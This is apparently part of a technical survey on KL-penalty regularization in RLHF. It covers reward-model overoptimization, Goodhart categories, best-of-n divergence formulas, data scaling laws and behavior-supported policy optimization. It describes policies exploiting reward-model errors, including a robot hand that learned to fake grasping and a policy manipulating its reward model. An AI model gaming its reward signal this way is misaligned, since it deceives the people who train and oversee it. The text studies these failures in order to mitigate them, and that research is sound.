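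A support constraint still requires an accurate estimate of μ. In the example with three actions, the imitation model gave the never-recorded third action a probability of 0.01, the same as each of the 100 well-recorded actions here, so a threshold of 0.005 would allow the never-recorded action too. The KL penalty is also the same in both cases, at 4.6 nats.

The experimental evidence for support constraints is mixed. Kumar and colleagues implemented theirs with maximum mean discrepancy, a distance computed from samples of two distributions, and argued that it suited support matching better than KL did. Wu and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two, and no clear benefit when they briefly tried divergences designed for matching support. *BRAC+* (Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna, 2021) gives an example that favors KL. When recorded actions cluster around two separate values,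 a policy centered between the clusters can have a low discrepancy while choosing actions that are rare in the data. The KL penalty is large for such a policy.

Wu and colleagues suggested that support made little difference because noise in their robot data mostly produced varied states, not varied actions in the same state. They expected the distinction to matter more in contextual bandits, where the learner sees a context, takes one action and receives a reward. Preference fine-tuning is almost exactly such a problem, with the prompt as the context and the whole response as the action. So their finding that KL works as well as the alternatives may not carry over to language models.

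A strict support constraint rules out only responses that have zero probability under the reference model. A language model normally gives every token some probability, and therefore every string, so the constraint excludes nothing, not even the glitch in the four-summary example.

A probability threshold above zero works badly for whole responses because almost any long response is extremely improbable. A threshold low enough to allow an ordinary summary would also allow a short piece of nonsense. Thresholds on single tokens work better because they can allow a long chain of fairly likely tokens and exclude one very unlikely token. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the idea of support to language models, and a later section covers the results.

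### Where the two settings differ

The table compares the standard offline problem with fine-tuning against a fixed reward model.

| | Offline reinforcement learning | Preference fine-tuning | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity maximized | A value network that learns partly from its own estimates | A reward model's score for a finished response | Errors do not compound, but overestimates remain |
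| New actions in training | Usually none | Fresh responses, scored by the reward model | Little, because people do not judge them |
| Result of an action | Unknown, and estimated from records | Known exactly | The penalty measures drift more accurately |
| What the penalty measures distance from | The source of the data, or an imitation of it | A model that may have produced only part of the data | Weakens it |
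| Quality of that starting policy | Often poor | Usually good | The penalty has benefits unrelated to extrapolation |

**Results of actions.** The data give only a rough idea of where a robot will end up when it moves, but when a language model adds a token, the next state is the old text plus that token, as Jaques and colleagues pointed out in the melody paper. This removes one of the three sources of extrapolation error, the finite sample that misrepresents where an action leads, except in conversation, where the next state depends on what a person says. Because the transitions are known, the KL penalty is also a better measure of drift from μ in language models. The policy update in BRAC averages the penalty over recorded states, but a policy that stays close to μ in each of them can still reach unrecorded ones. Levine and colleagues give a bound on this drift that grows with 1/(1 − γ)²,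 a factor of 10,000 at γ = 0.99, and call it very loose. For text, the KL divergence between whole responses already includes the drift, because it adds up the differences at the partial texts that the policy itself writes.

The word "offline" means different things in language-model fine-tuning and in offline reinforcement learning. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual language-model convention, in which a method is online if the current policy keeps generating new responses for a reward model to score. By the standard of offline reinforcement learning, such a method is still offline if the reward model is frozen. The policy can try new responses, but its only feedback comes from a network trained on old human judgments. If that network overrates a flawed response, sampling the response again does not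 correct the error.

A closer parallel in reinforcement learning is model-based offline learning, which fits a simulator to the recorded data and then trains the policy in it. One such method, MOPO, lowers the reward for simulated transitions that seem unreliable. In preference fine-tuning, the text needs no simulator, so the reward model is the only learned part of the environment. The comparison suggests penalizing responses on which the reward model is unreliable, whereas the KL penalty applies to responses that are unlikely under the reference model.

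Collecting new human labels during training changes the setting. In their online runs, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times on new human judgments of the current policy's outputs. A labeler who sees a glitch can rate it poorly, much as an agent that tries a bad action learns its true value. The extrapolation argument is weaker for such a run, but the penalty still measures distance from the original model, so it may discourage responses that the retrained reward model now scores accurately.

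Sampling fresh responses also affects whether training reaches the right policy. Tang and colleagues compared algorithms on a small problem in which the responses came from the reference model instead of the current policy. The usual policy update with a KL penalty did not reach π*. Training did reach π* with a loss based on the condition, derived in the previous section, that r − β log(π/π_ref) is the same for every response at the optimum. So although the two settings share a formula for the best policy, a training procedure that works in one may fail in the other. Direct preference methods such as DPO are closer to offline reinforcement learning in this respect, because they learn from a fixed set of responses.

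**Compounding errors.** In offline reinforcement learning, errors in value estimates spread backward to earlier states. Under Kumar and colleagues' bound, the total error can reach 100 if each round of training adds an error of at most 1 and γ is 0.99. If a reward model is wrong by 1 about a response, that error does not grow. Stiennon and colleagues gave a reward only for complete summaries, with no discount. PPO does train a value network to make its updates less noisy, but newly scored responses keep correcting it.

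This removes the most dramatic failures, in which value estimates grow without limit. It also removes a failure that can occur even with behavior regularization. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider mild, the estimated value of the policy can keep rising with every update even when a KL constraint holds the policy near the data. They had to add a separate penalty on the value network to stop it. This feedback between the policy and its value estimates does not arise with a frozen reward model.

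The other part of the argument still applies, because maximization favors whatever the network overrates. It did so in the four-summary example, which involved no learned values of future states. Human judgments are also noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues' researchers each chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time on sentiment and summaries. A reward model can therefore be wrong even about responses like those it was trained on, and staying close to the data does not correct such errors.

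Robotics researchers often use behavior regularization on data from a poor policy, where staying close has a clear drawback. A chatbot's reference model, by contrast, has learned grammar, facts and many useful habits that the reward model may not measure. The dialog bots of Jaques and colleagues are an extreme case, since raters preferred the unmodified model to every trained version. A penalty for moving away from such a model would help even if the reward model made no extrapolation errors, as long as its reward left out something that people care about.

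Of the differences, the source of the data weakens the comparison most. A penalty against extrapolation should measure distance from the responses that trained the reward model, and papers disagree about how well the reference model represents those responses. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) explains the penalty on the grounds that reward models usually learn from the reference model's outputs. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) says the responses may come from the supervised model, stronger models such as GPT-4, or people, which makes the true behavior policy impossible to calculate. It uses the supervised model as a substitute because that model was trained on part of the same data.

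Substituting the reference model for the behavior policy can fail in two ways. If many of the compared responses came from a stronger model, the reward model may score that style accurately while the reference model rarely produces it, so the penalty blocks a safe improvement. Or the reference model may often write a kind of response that the comparisons left out, and the penalty does little to discourage it even though the reward model's scores for it are unreliable. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* warns that policy constraints can fail dramatically when the estimate of the behavior policy is wrong.

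The only test of this among the early language experiments found little effect. In the 2019 dialog study, Jaques and colleagues also tried a reference built as a weighted average of many dialog models, to reflect the variety of models that generated the batch. The bot scored 14.4 in total, against 14.7 for the same method with a single pretrained model. The margin of error was nearly 2 points, so the experiment could not have detected a modest advantage for either.

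## Does the penalty stop answers from getting worse as training goes on?

A large enough penalty keeps a policy from reaching the point where its answers start to get worse. But in the experiment that tested this most directly, runs with a penalty produced no better answers than a run without one did at the same distance from the reference model.

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI saw the decline in 2020. They trained summarization policies against an early version of their reward model, using a range of penalty coefficients (β), and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. As β got smaller, the labelers' approval fell further below the reward model's prediction, and eventually the two were negatively correlated. Researchers call the stage of training when proxy reward still rises but gold reward falls "overoptimization".

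### A reward model in place of the labelers

Tracing the decline in detail takes more human judgments than most projects can collect, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead of people. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project on following written instructions, and used its scores as the gold reward. A fine-tuned policy wrote pairs of responses to instructions, and the response with the higher gold score won each pair. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The team kept a tenth for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized responses against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They set the starting policy's average gold reward to 0 and measured gains in standard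 deviations.

This design measures the gap between a proxy and the larger model it imitates, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this its main limitation.

They optimized the proxy score in two ways. One was PPO, with β set to 0 in all but one set of runs. The other was best-of-n, which involves no training. The reference model writes n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score.

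Best-of-n still amounts to a policy, and Stiennon and colleagues had given a formula for its KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose that no two responses tie, and place each on a scale u from 0 to 1 according to the share of the reference model's responses that score below it. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n samples lands at u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the log-ratio between the two policies is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u over the selected responses is −1/n, which gives

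KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence is 0.19 nats for best-of-2, about 6 nats for best-of-1,000 and about 10 nats for best-of-60,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. The paper also shows that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula is therefore close for long answers, almost all of which are extremely improbable.

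### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. Gold reward follows d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where a and b (the paper's α and β) are coefficients fitted separately for each method.

Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at log d = a/b − 1.

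| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
| Peaks at d = | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| Back to the starting level at d = | a/b | exp(a/b) |

A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2 for best-of-n. Gold reward then peaks at 1.25 standard deviations when d is 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. It returns to its starting level at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples, so best-of-n could hardly lose the whole gain in practice. The reinforcement learning curve declines more gradually, returning to its starting level at 2.7 times the distance of its peak, compared with twice for best-of-n. But a training run can reach large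 distances with little compute, so it could lose the whole gain.

The evidence for the best-of-n formula is strong. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, then repeated the experiment with n up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain. Its slope at d = 0 is infinite, which cannot be right, but the researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

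There is also a theoretical reason to expect the best-of-n shape near the reference model. For a small tilt, as the second section showed, the gains in proxy reward and gold reward are both proportional to d. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) adds the next term, so that the gain is A·d + B·d². If B is negative, this has the same form as the best-of-n formula. Choi, Nam and Lee estimated A and B from repeated human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, and found that including B made their predictions of the gains on held-out items more accurate. Their test stopped at 0.10 nats, so it supports the formula for the start of the curve but not for the peak.

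Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models let the policy move further from the reference model before gold reward fell. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same data changed nothing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score. The two policies' gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

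These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look different. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", so its scores are a questionable measure of quality on any one prompt.

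### What changing β did

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied β, with 1.2 billion parameters in both the policy and the proxy. Without a penalty, the divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. With larger values of β, it leveled off. All the runs followed the same curve of gold reward against divergence. A run with a large β stopped partway along the curve, while a run with no penalty continued past that point.

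The penalty therefore worked like early stopping. It prevents the decline if the run settles before the peak, but it does not raise the peak. If β is too small, the run settles past the peak, and if β is too large, the policy misses some of the available gain.

The penalty did increase proxy reward at a given divergence, as the theory of π* predicts, but it did not increase gold reward. The gap between the two scores was therefore always larger with the penalty than without it, so the team left the penalty out of all its other experiments.

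Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Even in their runs with β = 0, PPO slowed the drift from the starting model, because it discourages each update from moving far from a recent version of the policy. They could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold reward came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences. The team reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With a single 44-million-parameter proxy, only a penalty coefficient of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization, and it significantly lowered the final gold reward. Perfectly timed early stopping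 would have preserved the peak reward, so this penalty probably stopped the policy from reaching it. With the lowest score from five reward models as the reward, a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated overoptimization with no notable loss of gold reward.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* compared several penalty coefficients and also found that gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed close to the reference model. The same pattern appears in methods that train directly on preferences. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) fits the curve from Gao and colleagues to results from these methods.

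The decline also persists with newer models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on creative writing, using a loss that refers to a fixed reference model. A language model judge reasoned before choosing the better of two newly generated responses. The researchers measured quality with Elo ratings computed from a 32-billion-parameter gold model's choices between stories. The policy's rating peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. At that point, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge was slightly better, at 542.

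### Divergence across training methods

PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and it also diverged far more before it overoptimized. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier compared PPO and best-of-n policies with the same average reward. Labelers found them about equally good, but the PPO policy was further from the supervised model.

The formula for best-of-n can only overstate its divergence, so an error in the formula would not explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that much of PPO's divergence has nothing to do with reward. Each update starts from the previous one, and any change in the policy's wording adds to the divergence, even if it doesn't affect the score. By contrast, Yang and colleagues proved that, in the limit of long responses, best-of-n comes close to the best trade-off between reward and divergence.

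Conversely, Gao and colleagues point out that a small but well-aimed change could alter a model's behavior a great deal within a small KL budget. They conclude that researchers should not use KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO peaked at a higher gold reward.

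The four-summary example from the second section shows how much the method can matter at a fixed divergence. The table compares best-of-4 with the π* that has the same divergence, at a β of about 1.16.

| | KL, nats | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Chance of the glitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.04% |
| π* at β ≈ 1.16 | 0.46 | 1.05 | 0.04 | 6% |

The tilted policy necessarily has the higher proxy reward, but its gold reward is barely above zero. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the glitch's score of 8 has the same effect as a score of 3 would. The factor exp(r/β) depends on the size of the score, which is what the reward model gets most wrong in this example.

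Training can also produce a smaller reward gain than the theory allows at a given KL divergence. Choi and colleagues trained a model with DPO, scored it with a separate reward model, and found about half the gain that the ideal tilted policy would have at the same divergence.

### How much gain the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They argue that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows like √min(log M, K).

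Their model is a simple selection problem. There is a long list of possible responses, and the gold reward of each is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p, so p measures the overlap between prompts. At p = 1, every response suits every prompt. The reference policy chooses among the suitable responses without any information about their rewards, and therefore earns μ on average. The trained policy can use M comparisons, which somebody selected without knowing the rewards. Its gain over μ is at most

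σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof establishes two separate ceilings, one from the budget and one from the data.

The second section showed that, for any reward, including the gold reward, E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) is at most β log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. Averaged over random draws of the rewards, β log Z is at most μ + σ²/(2β), because the reward of the reference policy's choice is a random draw from the bell curve. A policy whose KL from the reference is at most K therefore gains at most βK + σ²/(2β) over μ on average. This bound holds for every positive β and is smallest at β = σ/√(2K), where it equals σ√(2K).

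M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other response, whose expected reward remains μ. The policy therefore cannot do better on average than the best suitable response that was compared. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are suitable. The expected value of the largest of N draws from the bell curve is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A more careful version of this step replaces N with 1 + 2pM, which allows for prompts where no suitable response was compared.

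With full overlap between prompts (p = 1), the data ceiling is about 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only 37%. If each response suits only one prompt in a hundred, the same increase in data raises the ceiling from 2.3 to 4.2.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen dataset can come within a constant factor of the bound. They pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking of those responses. With M = 300,000 comparisons, this covers 774 responses. The policy then draws a random subset of about e^K suitable responses and takes the highest-ranked one. The same growth rate holds, with a different constant, when the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model.

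The independence assumption is the most doubtful part of the model. A real reward model learns features that carry over from one response to another, so a comparison also provides information about responses that nobody compared. The theorem also puts a ceiling on gold reward but doesn't show that it declines. In the construction, the proxy score is the expected gold reward given the data, so a policy that optimizes this proxy earns, on average, what the proxy predicts. Extra budget then brings no gain but does no harm. Gold reward can fall only if the proxy is a worse estimate of it than the data allow.

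### Testing the data law

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter model, giving 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in total. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on increasing amounts of these data, from two prompts to all 1,000.

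For the evaluation, the researchers sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They optimized against each proxy with best-of-n, for n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Reweighting the sampled responses by exp(r/β) instead of using best-of-n gave similar results. With noisy labels, which reversed about a third of the comparisons, the √(log M) curve still explained more than 94% of the variation.

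A curve in log M, without the square root, did almost as well, explaining 99.0% in the main test. It did slightly better than the square-root form with noisy labels and the smallest proxy. Log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so the two curves have nearly the same shape over that range. The results are convincing evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weak evidence for the square root. Each increase in M also added new prompts, so the experiment does not show the effect of collecting more comparisons on the same prompts.

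The main limitation is that Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. Both methods selected or reweighted responses that the reference model had already written, so the divergence could not exceed about 9 nats. Coste and colleagues' PPO runs went past 150 nats, although they used a different estimator of the divergence. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

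### Choosing a budget

The theorem suggests a KL budget of about log(pM). A smaller budget makes the policy miss gains that the data could support, while a larger one adds no reliable gains and risks letting the policy exploit the proxy's errors. At p = 1, the data ceiling stops rising once K reaches 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. If the proxy's scores follow a bell curve under the reference model, the corresponding β falls only from 0.27 to 0.19 times the standard deviation of those scores. A developer who collects much more data should therefore loosen the penalty only slightly.

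These figures are unsafe as settings for PPO. They assume that all of a policy's divergence goes toward raising reward, but much of PPO's divergence comes from other changes. A limit of 13 nats could stop a PPO run long before its peak. Nobody knows p for a real dataset either. The theorem is more useful for showing how the limit should change with the data than for setting its absolute size. To find the peak, a developer needs a measure of quality other than the proxy, such as human ratings of several checkpoints.

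Collecting new labels during training is another way to avoid the decline. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement learning formula implies if a developer retrains the reward model k times and covers a distance of d/k in each round. Assuming that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up, the total gold reward is

k · (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

The new labels therefore add b·d·log k to the gold reward of a policy that has moved the same total distance. The gain cannot grow forever with k, because when the rounds are many and short, each one falls in the region near d = 0 where the formula fails. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction, but it fits Ziegler and colleagues' earlier finding that labelers preferred summaries from a policy trained with new labels.

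## Do the reward model's mistakes come from unfamiliar answers?

Some of the mistakes do, probably including the most damaging ones. Training moves a policy toward answers unlike those that people compared, and reward models are less accurate on such answers. In one set of experiments, keeping the policy away from unfamiliar answers prevented the decline in gold reward. But gold reward can also decline when every candidate answer comes from the reference model, so reward models also make mistakes on familiar answers.

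### What makes gold reward fall

As the second section showed, lowering β changes gold reward in proportion to its covariance with proxy reward under the current policy. If X is the gold reward of an answer and E is the reward model's error on it, the proxy score is X + E, and the covariance is

Cov(X, X + E) = Var(X) + Cov(X, E).

The variance of gold reward is never negative, so gold reward falls only if its covariance with the error is negative and larger in size than the variance. This happens when the reward model overrates bad answers by enough to reverse the usual ranking. In the four-summary example at β = 2, the variance is 0.44 and the covariance is −0.48, mainly because the reward model scores the glitch 13 points too high.

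Gao and colleagues discuss where such errors could come from, using categories from Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy of Goodhart's law. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

**Noise.** In "regressional" Goodhart, the error is random and unrelated to quality, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing the luckiest error. If gold reward and error are independent and both follow bell curves, the average gold reward of answers with proxy score r is

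mean gold reward + (r − mean proxy reward) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(E)).

When the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is 2 points above average in gold reward, and one that scores 8 points above is 4 points above. The gap between the two scores grows, but gold reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues proved nearly the same result for errors confined to a small range, and concluded that such noise could not by itself have caused the falling gold reward in their curves.

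For π*, the best policy under the penalty, the conclusion does not depend on bell curves. The tilt multiplies each answer's probability by exp(X/β) × exp(E/β). Because these factors are separate, gold reward and error remain independent at every β if they are independent under the reference model. Their covariance therefore stays at zero, and gold reward cannot fall. A later section covers the exception, where the error has such heavy tails that the average of exp(E/β) is infinite.

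Causal Goodhart has a similar effect. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Training then makes answers longer but no more informative, which wastes effort without making them worse.

In "extremal" Goodhart, a pattern that holds in the training data fails outside it. For example, longer answers might be better at every length in the data, and the reward model might keep raising its scores at lengths where more text no longer helps. In other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, the OpenAI team saw optimized policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. Gao and colleagues expected this kind of extrapolation to be the main reason for the decline and for the coefficient b in their curves. Their indirect evidence was that the coefficient shrank smoothly as reward models got larger, which they interpreted as increasing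 robustness.

Labels can be wrong because people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model could reproduce such labels perfectly and still reward the wrong behavior. This kind of error cannot explain the declines described so far, because the gold models and labelers that judged quality also supplied the labels. These errors would add harm that those measurements miss. Occasional slips by labelers are different because they add noise to the training data.

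The taxonomy also includes "adversarial" Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this.

| Cause | Gold reward under continued optimization | Accuracy of the proxy, judged by the labels | Effect of new labels on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Rises more slowly than proxy reward | Imperfect everywhere | Little, by Gao and colleagues' formula |
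| Extrapolation | Rises, then falls | Lower on unfamiliar answers | Corrects the errors |
| Wrong labels | Can keep rising while real quality falls | Can be high everywhere | Repeats the mistake |

### Keeping the policy on supported tokens

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence for extrapolation, in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. To tell whether an answer resembles the reward model's training data, they kept the language model's next-token output in the reward model, alongside the score. They trained the network both to score preferred responses higher and to predict each next token in the preference dataset. The extra task barely changed the accuracy of the scores.

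The next-token output estimates μ, the behavior policy of the reward data, which gives the probability that text in the dataset would continue with a given token. In theory, a token is unsupported if μ gives it zero probability, but the researchers used a threshold of 0.0001. They counted a whole response as unsupported if it contained any unsupported token, reasoning that a language model writes everything after that token as a continuation of unfamiliar text.

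The experiments followed the synthetic design of Gao and colleagues. A gold model with 8 billion parameters learned from 57,000 preference pairs and then relabeled 30,000 pairs to train proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was Alpaca-7B, an open instruction-following model. The team paired each response the policy wrote during PPO training with the initial model's response to the same prompt. When the trained policy's response was supported, the proxy picked the same winner as the gold model 75.91% of the time, about as often as on the test set. When it was unsupported, agreement fell to 58.10%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The share of unsupported responses rose during training.

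Dai and colleagues then tried to keep the policy from writing such responses. In PPO, a value network estimates the reward that a partial answer will eventually earn. Their method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), changes the training target for that network only where the policy has used an unsupported token:

- if μ(token | text so far) is above the threshold, the target is the ordinary Bellman target;
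- otherwise, the target is a fixed floor, lower than any value the policy could really obtain.

Suppose that at some point in an answer the policy chooses a supported token 90% of the time, leading to a score of 2, and an unsupported token 10% of the time, leading to an overrated score of 8. The expected score is 2.6. The unsupported token scores 5.4 above that, so ordinary training makes it more common. If the unsupported token is instead assigned a floor of −15, the value used in the main experiments, the expected value is 0.3 and the token is 15.3 below it, so training suppresses it. Once the token has disappeared, the expected value is 2, the same as the ordinary calculation gives for the remaining policy.

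Dai and colleagues proved in general that, for a policy that uses only supported tokens, the values their method assigns to those tokens equal the ordinary ones. The KL penalty lacks this property because it also lowers the return for a familiar token that the policy uses more often than the reference model does.

In the runs where gold reward declined, the number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply. Under BSPO, that number stayed low throughout, and gold reward kept rising with all three sizes of proxy. It did so even at KL divergences larger than those where gold reward had begun to decline in runs with only a KL penalty. So in these experiments, a policy could move far from the reference model without a decline in gold reward, as long as it stayed on text that the reward data supported. The method also worked when the researchers reversed 15% of the labels, and on a second,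 smaller dataset.

### Does the experiment identify the cause?

The gap between 75.91% and 58.10% is the largest from three runs with different random seeds. The other two runs gave 71.56% against 62.25% and 74.81% against 59.01%. The average gap is still about 14 percentage points.

Extrapolation may not explain the whole gap. PPO raises the proxy score, so the proxy will usually rank a response from late in training above the initial model's response. The proxy's accuracy on these pairs is therefore close to the share of prompts on which the gold model also prefers the later response. That share falls whenever the policy gets worse for any reason. Unsupported responses were more common late in training, so part of the gap could come from when the policy wrote them. Comparing supported and unsupported responses from the same stage of training would separate the two effects.

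Length could also contribute. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsupported, 95% of 50-token answers would be fully supported, but only 61% of 500-token answers. Longer answers are therefore more likely to be labeled "unsupported", and a reward model might misjudge them for other reasons. Under PPO, responses grew until they approached the maximum length.

A related problem is that the threshold makes the method treat very improbable tokens as absent from the data, but an unusual surname is an improbable next token even in a familiar kind of sentence. BSPO worked well with thresholds of 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000001, but improved more slowly at 0.001 and at 0.0000001. The researchers suggest that a high threshold flags ordinary tokens and a low one misses unfamiliar ones.

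The gold model may also misjudge unfamiliar answers, because it too is a reward model trained on a limited set of comparisons. If an answer is unfamiliar to both the proxy and the gold model, their disagreement does not show which of them is wrong. Dai and colleagues partly addressed this by training a reward model directly on the original preference data and using GPT-4o as the judge. Between steps 79 and 158, PPO's win rate against the initial model fell from 50.8% to 46.8%, while BSPO's rose from 57.5% to 61.5%. The decline under PPO and its absence under BSPO therefore do not depend on a synthetic gold model, although GPT-4o is only a substitute for human judges.

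BSPO changed how training treated unsupported tokens, and the decline disappeared. This is much better evidence that such tokens matter than the accuracy figures, which only show a correlation. It doesn't settle why they matter, because suppressing improbable tokens probably also keeps text fluent, and BSPO's answers were shorter than PPO's. The published algorithm also keeps an ordinary KL penalty alongside the new target, although the researchers say that their comparison with a KL penalty alone is fair. A stricter control would suppress tokens that are rare under the reference model instead of the reward data. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from avoiding odd text in general.

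### Declines among the reference model's own answers

Best-of-n sampling tests more cleanly whether the decline requires unfamiliar answers, because the reference model writes all the candidates. Gao and colleagues also trained the proxy on responses from the initial policy, and gold reward still peaked and then fell. Coste and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with single reward models and up to 12,500 samples per prompt. Aouad and colleagues' best-of-n and reweighting experiments, in which the reference model wrote all the answers, also had a peak that depended on the amount of preference data.

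Answers outside the reference model's support cannot explain these results, because best-of-n picks its answer from n samples of the reference model. The chance that it returns a given answer is at most n times that answer's reference probability, which is zero outside the support.

The winning answers can still be rare in the training data. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on 90,000 comparisons, or 180,000 responses. A flaw that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear about 18 times, spread over many prompts. With 10,000 samples for a prompt, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the flaw, and if the proxy overrates the flaw enough, that sample wins. The flaw is therefore present in the training data, but much rarer there than among the answers that optimization selects.

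Label errors do the most damage on kinds of answer that appear in few comparisons. Suppose a flawed kind of answer should lose every comparison, but a quarter of the labels are randomly reversed. If it appears in three comparisons, there is a 16% chance that most of its labels are wrong. If it appears in 101, the chance is less than one in a million. So even when labeling mistakes are independent of answer quality, the trained reward model's errors can be concentrated on rare kinds of answer. Optimization then favors whichever of those kinds the reward model overrates.

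An experiment by Coste and colleagues fits this account. They averaged the scores of five reward models and used the average for best-of-n selection. Gold reward did not decline when the preference labels were correct, but it did decline when 25% of them were reversed, even though the supervised model had written all the candidates and all the responses in the labeled comparisons.

Noise and extrapolation are thus harder to separate than the categories suggest. An answer can be common, rare or absent in the reward data, and the reward model's errors probably grow as answers become rarer. A test that sorts answers only into supported and unsupported has no category for the rare ones.

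Work on correcting reward models also supports an intermediate answer. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimization as a result of distribution shift, the growing difference between the trained policy and the supervised model whose outputs people compared. The method retrains the reward model on the old comparisons using importance weighting, which gives more weight to responses that are more likely under the current policy than under the supervised model. Without any new labels, this made the reward model more accurate on the current policy's samples and led to a higher final reward, while standard PPO stagnated.

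Reweighting the comparisons adds no information about answers that were never compared, so its success suggests that some of the reward model's errors concern answers that were in the data but had little influence on the fit. The paper also shows that standard training may miss the optimal policy even with unlimited data from the supervised model.

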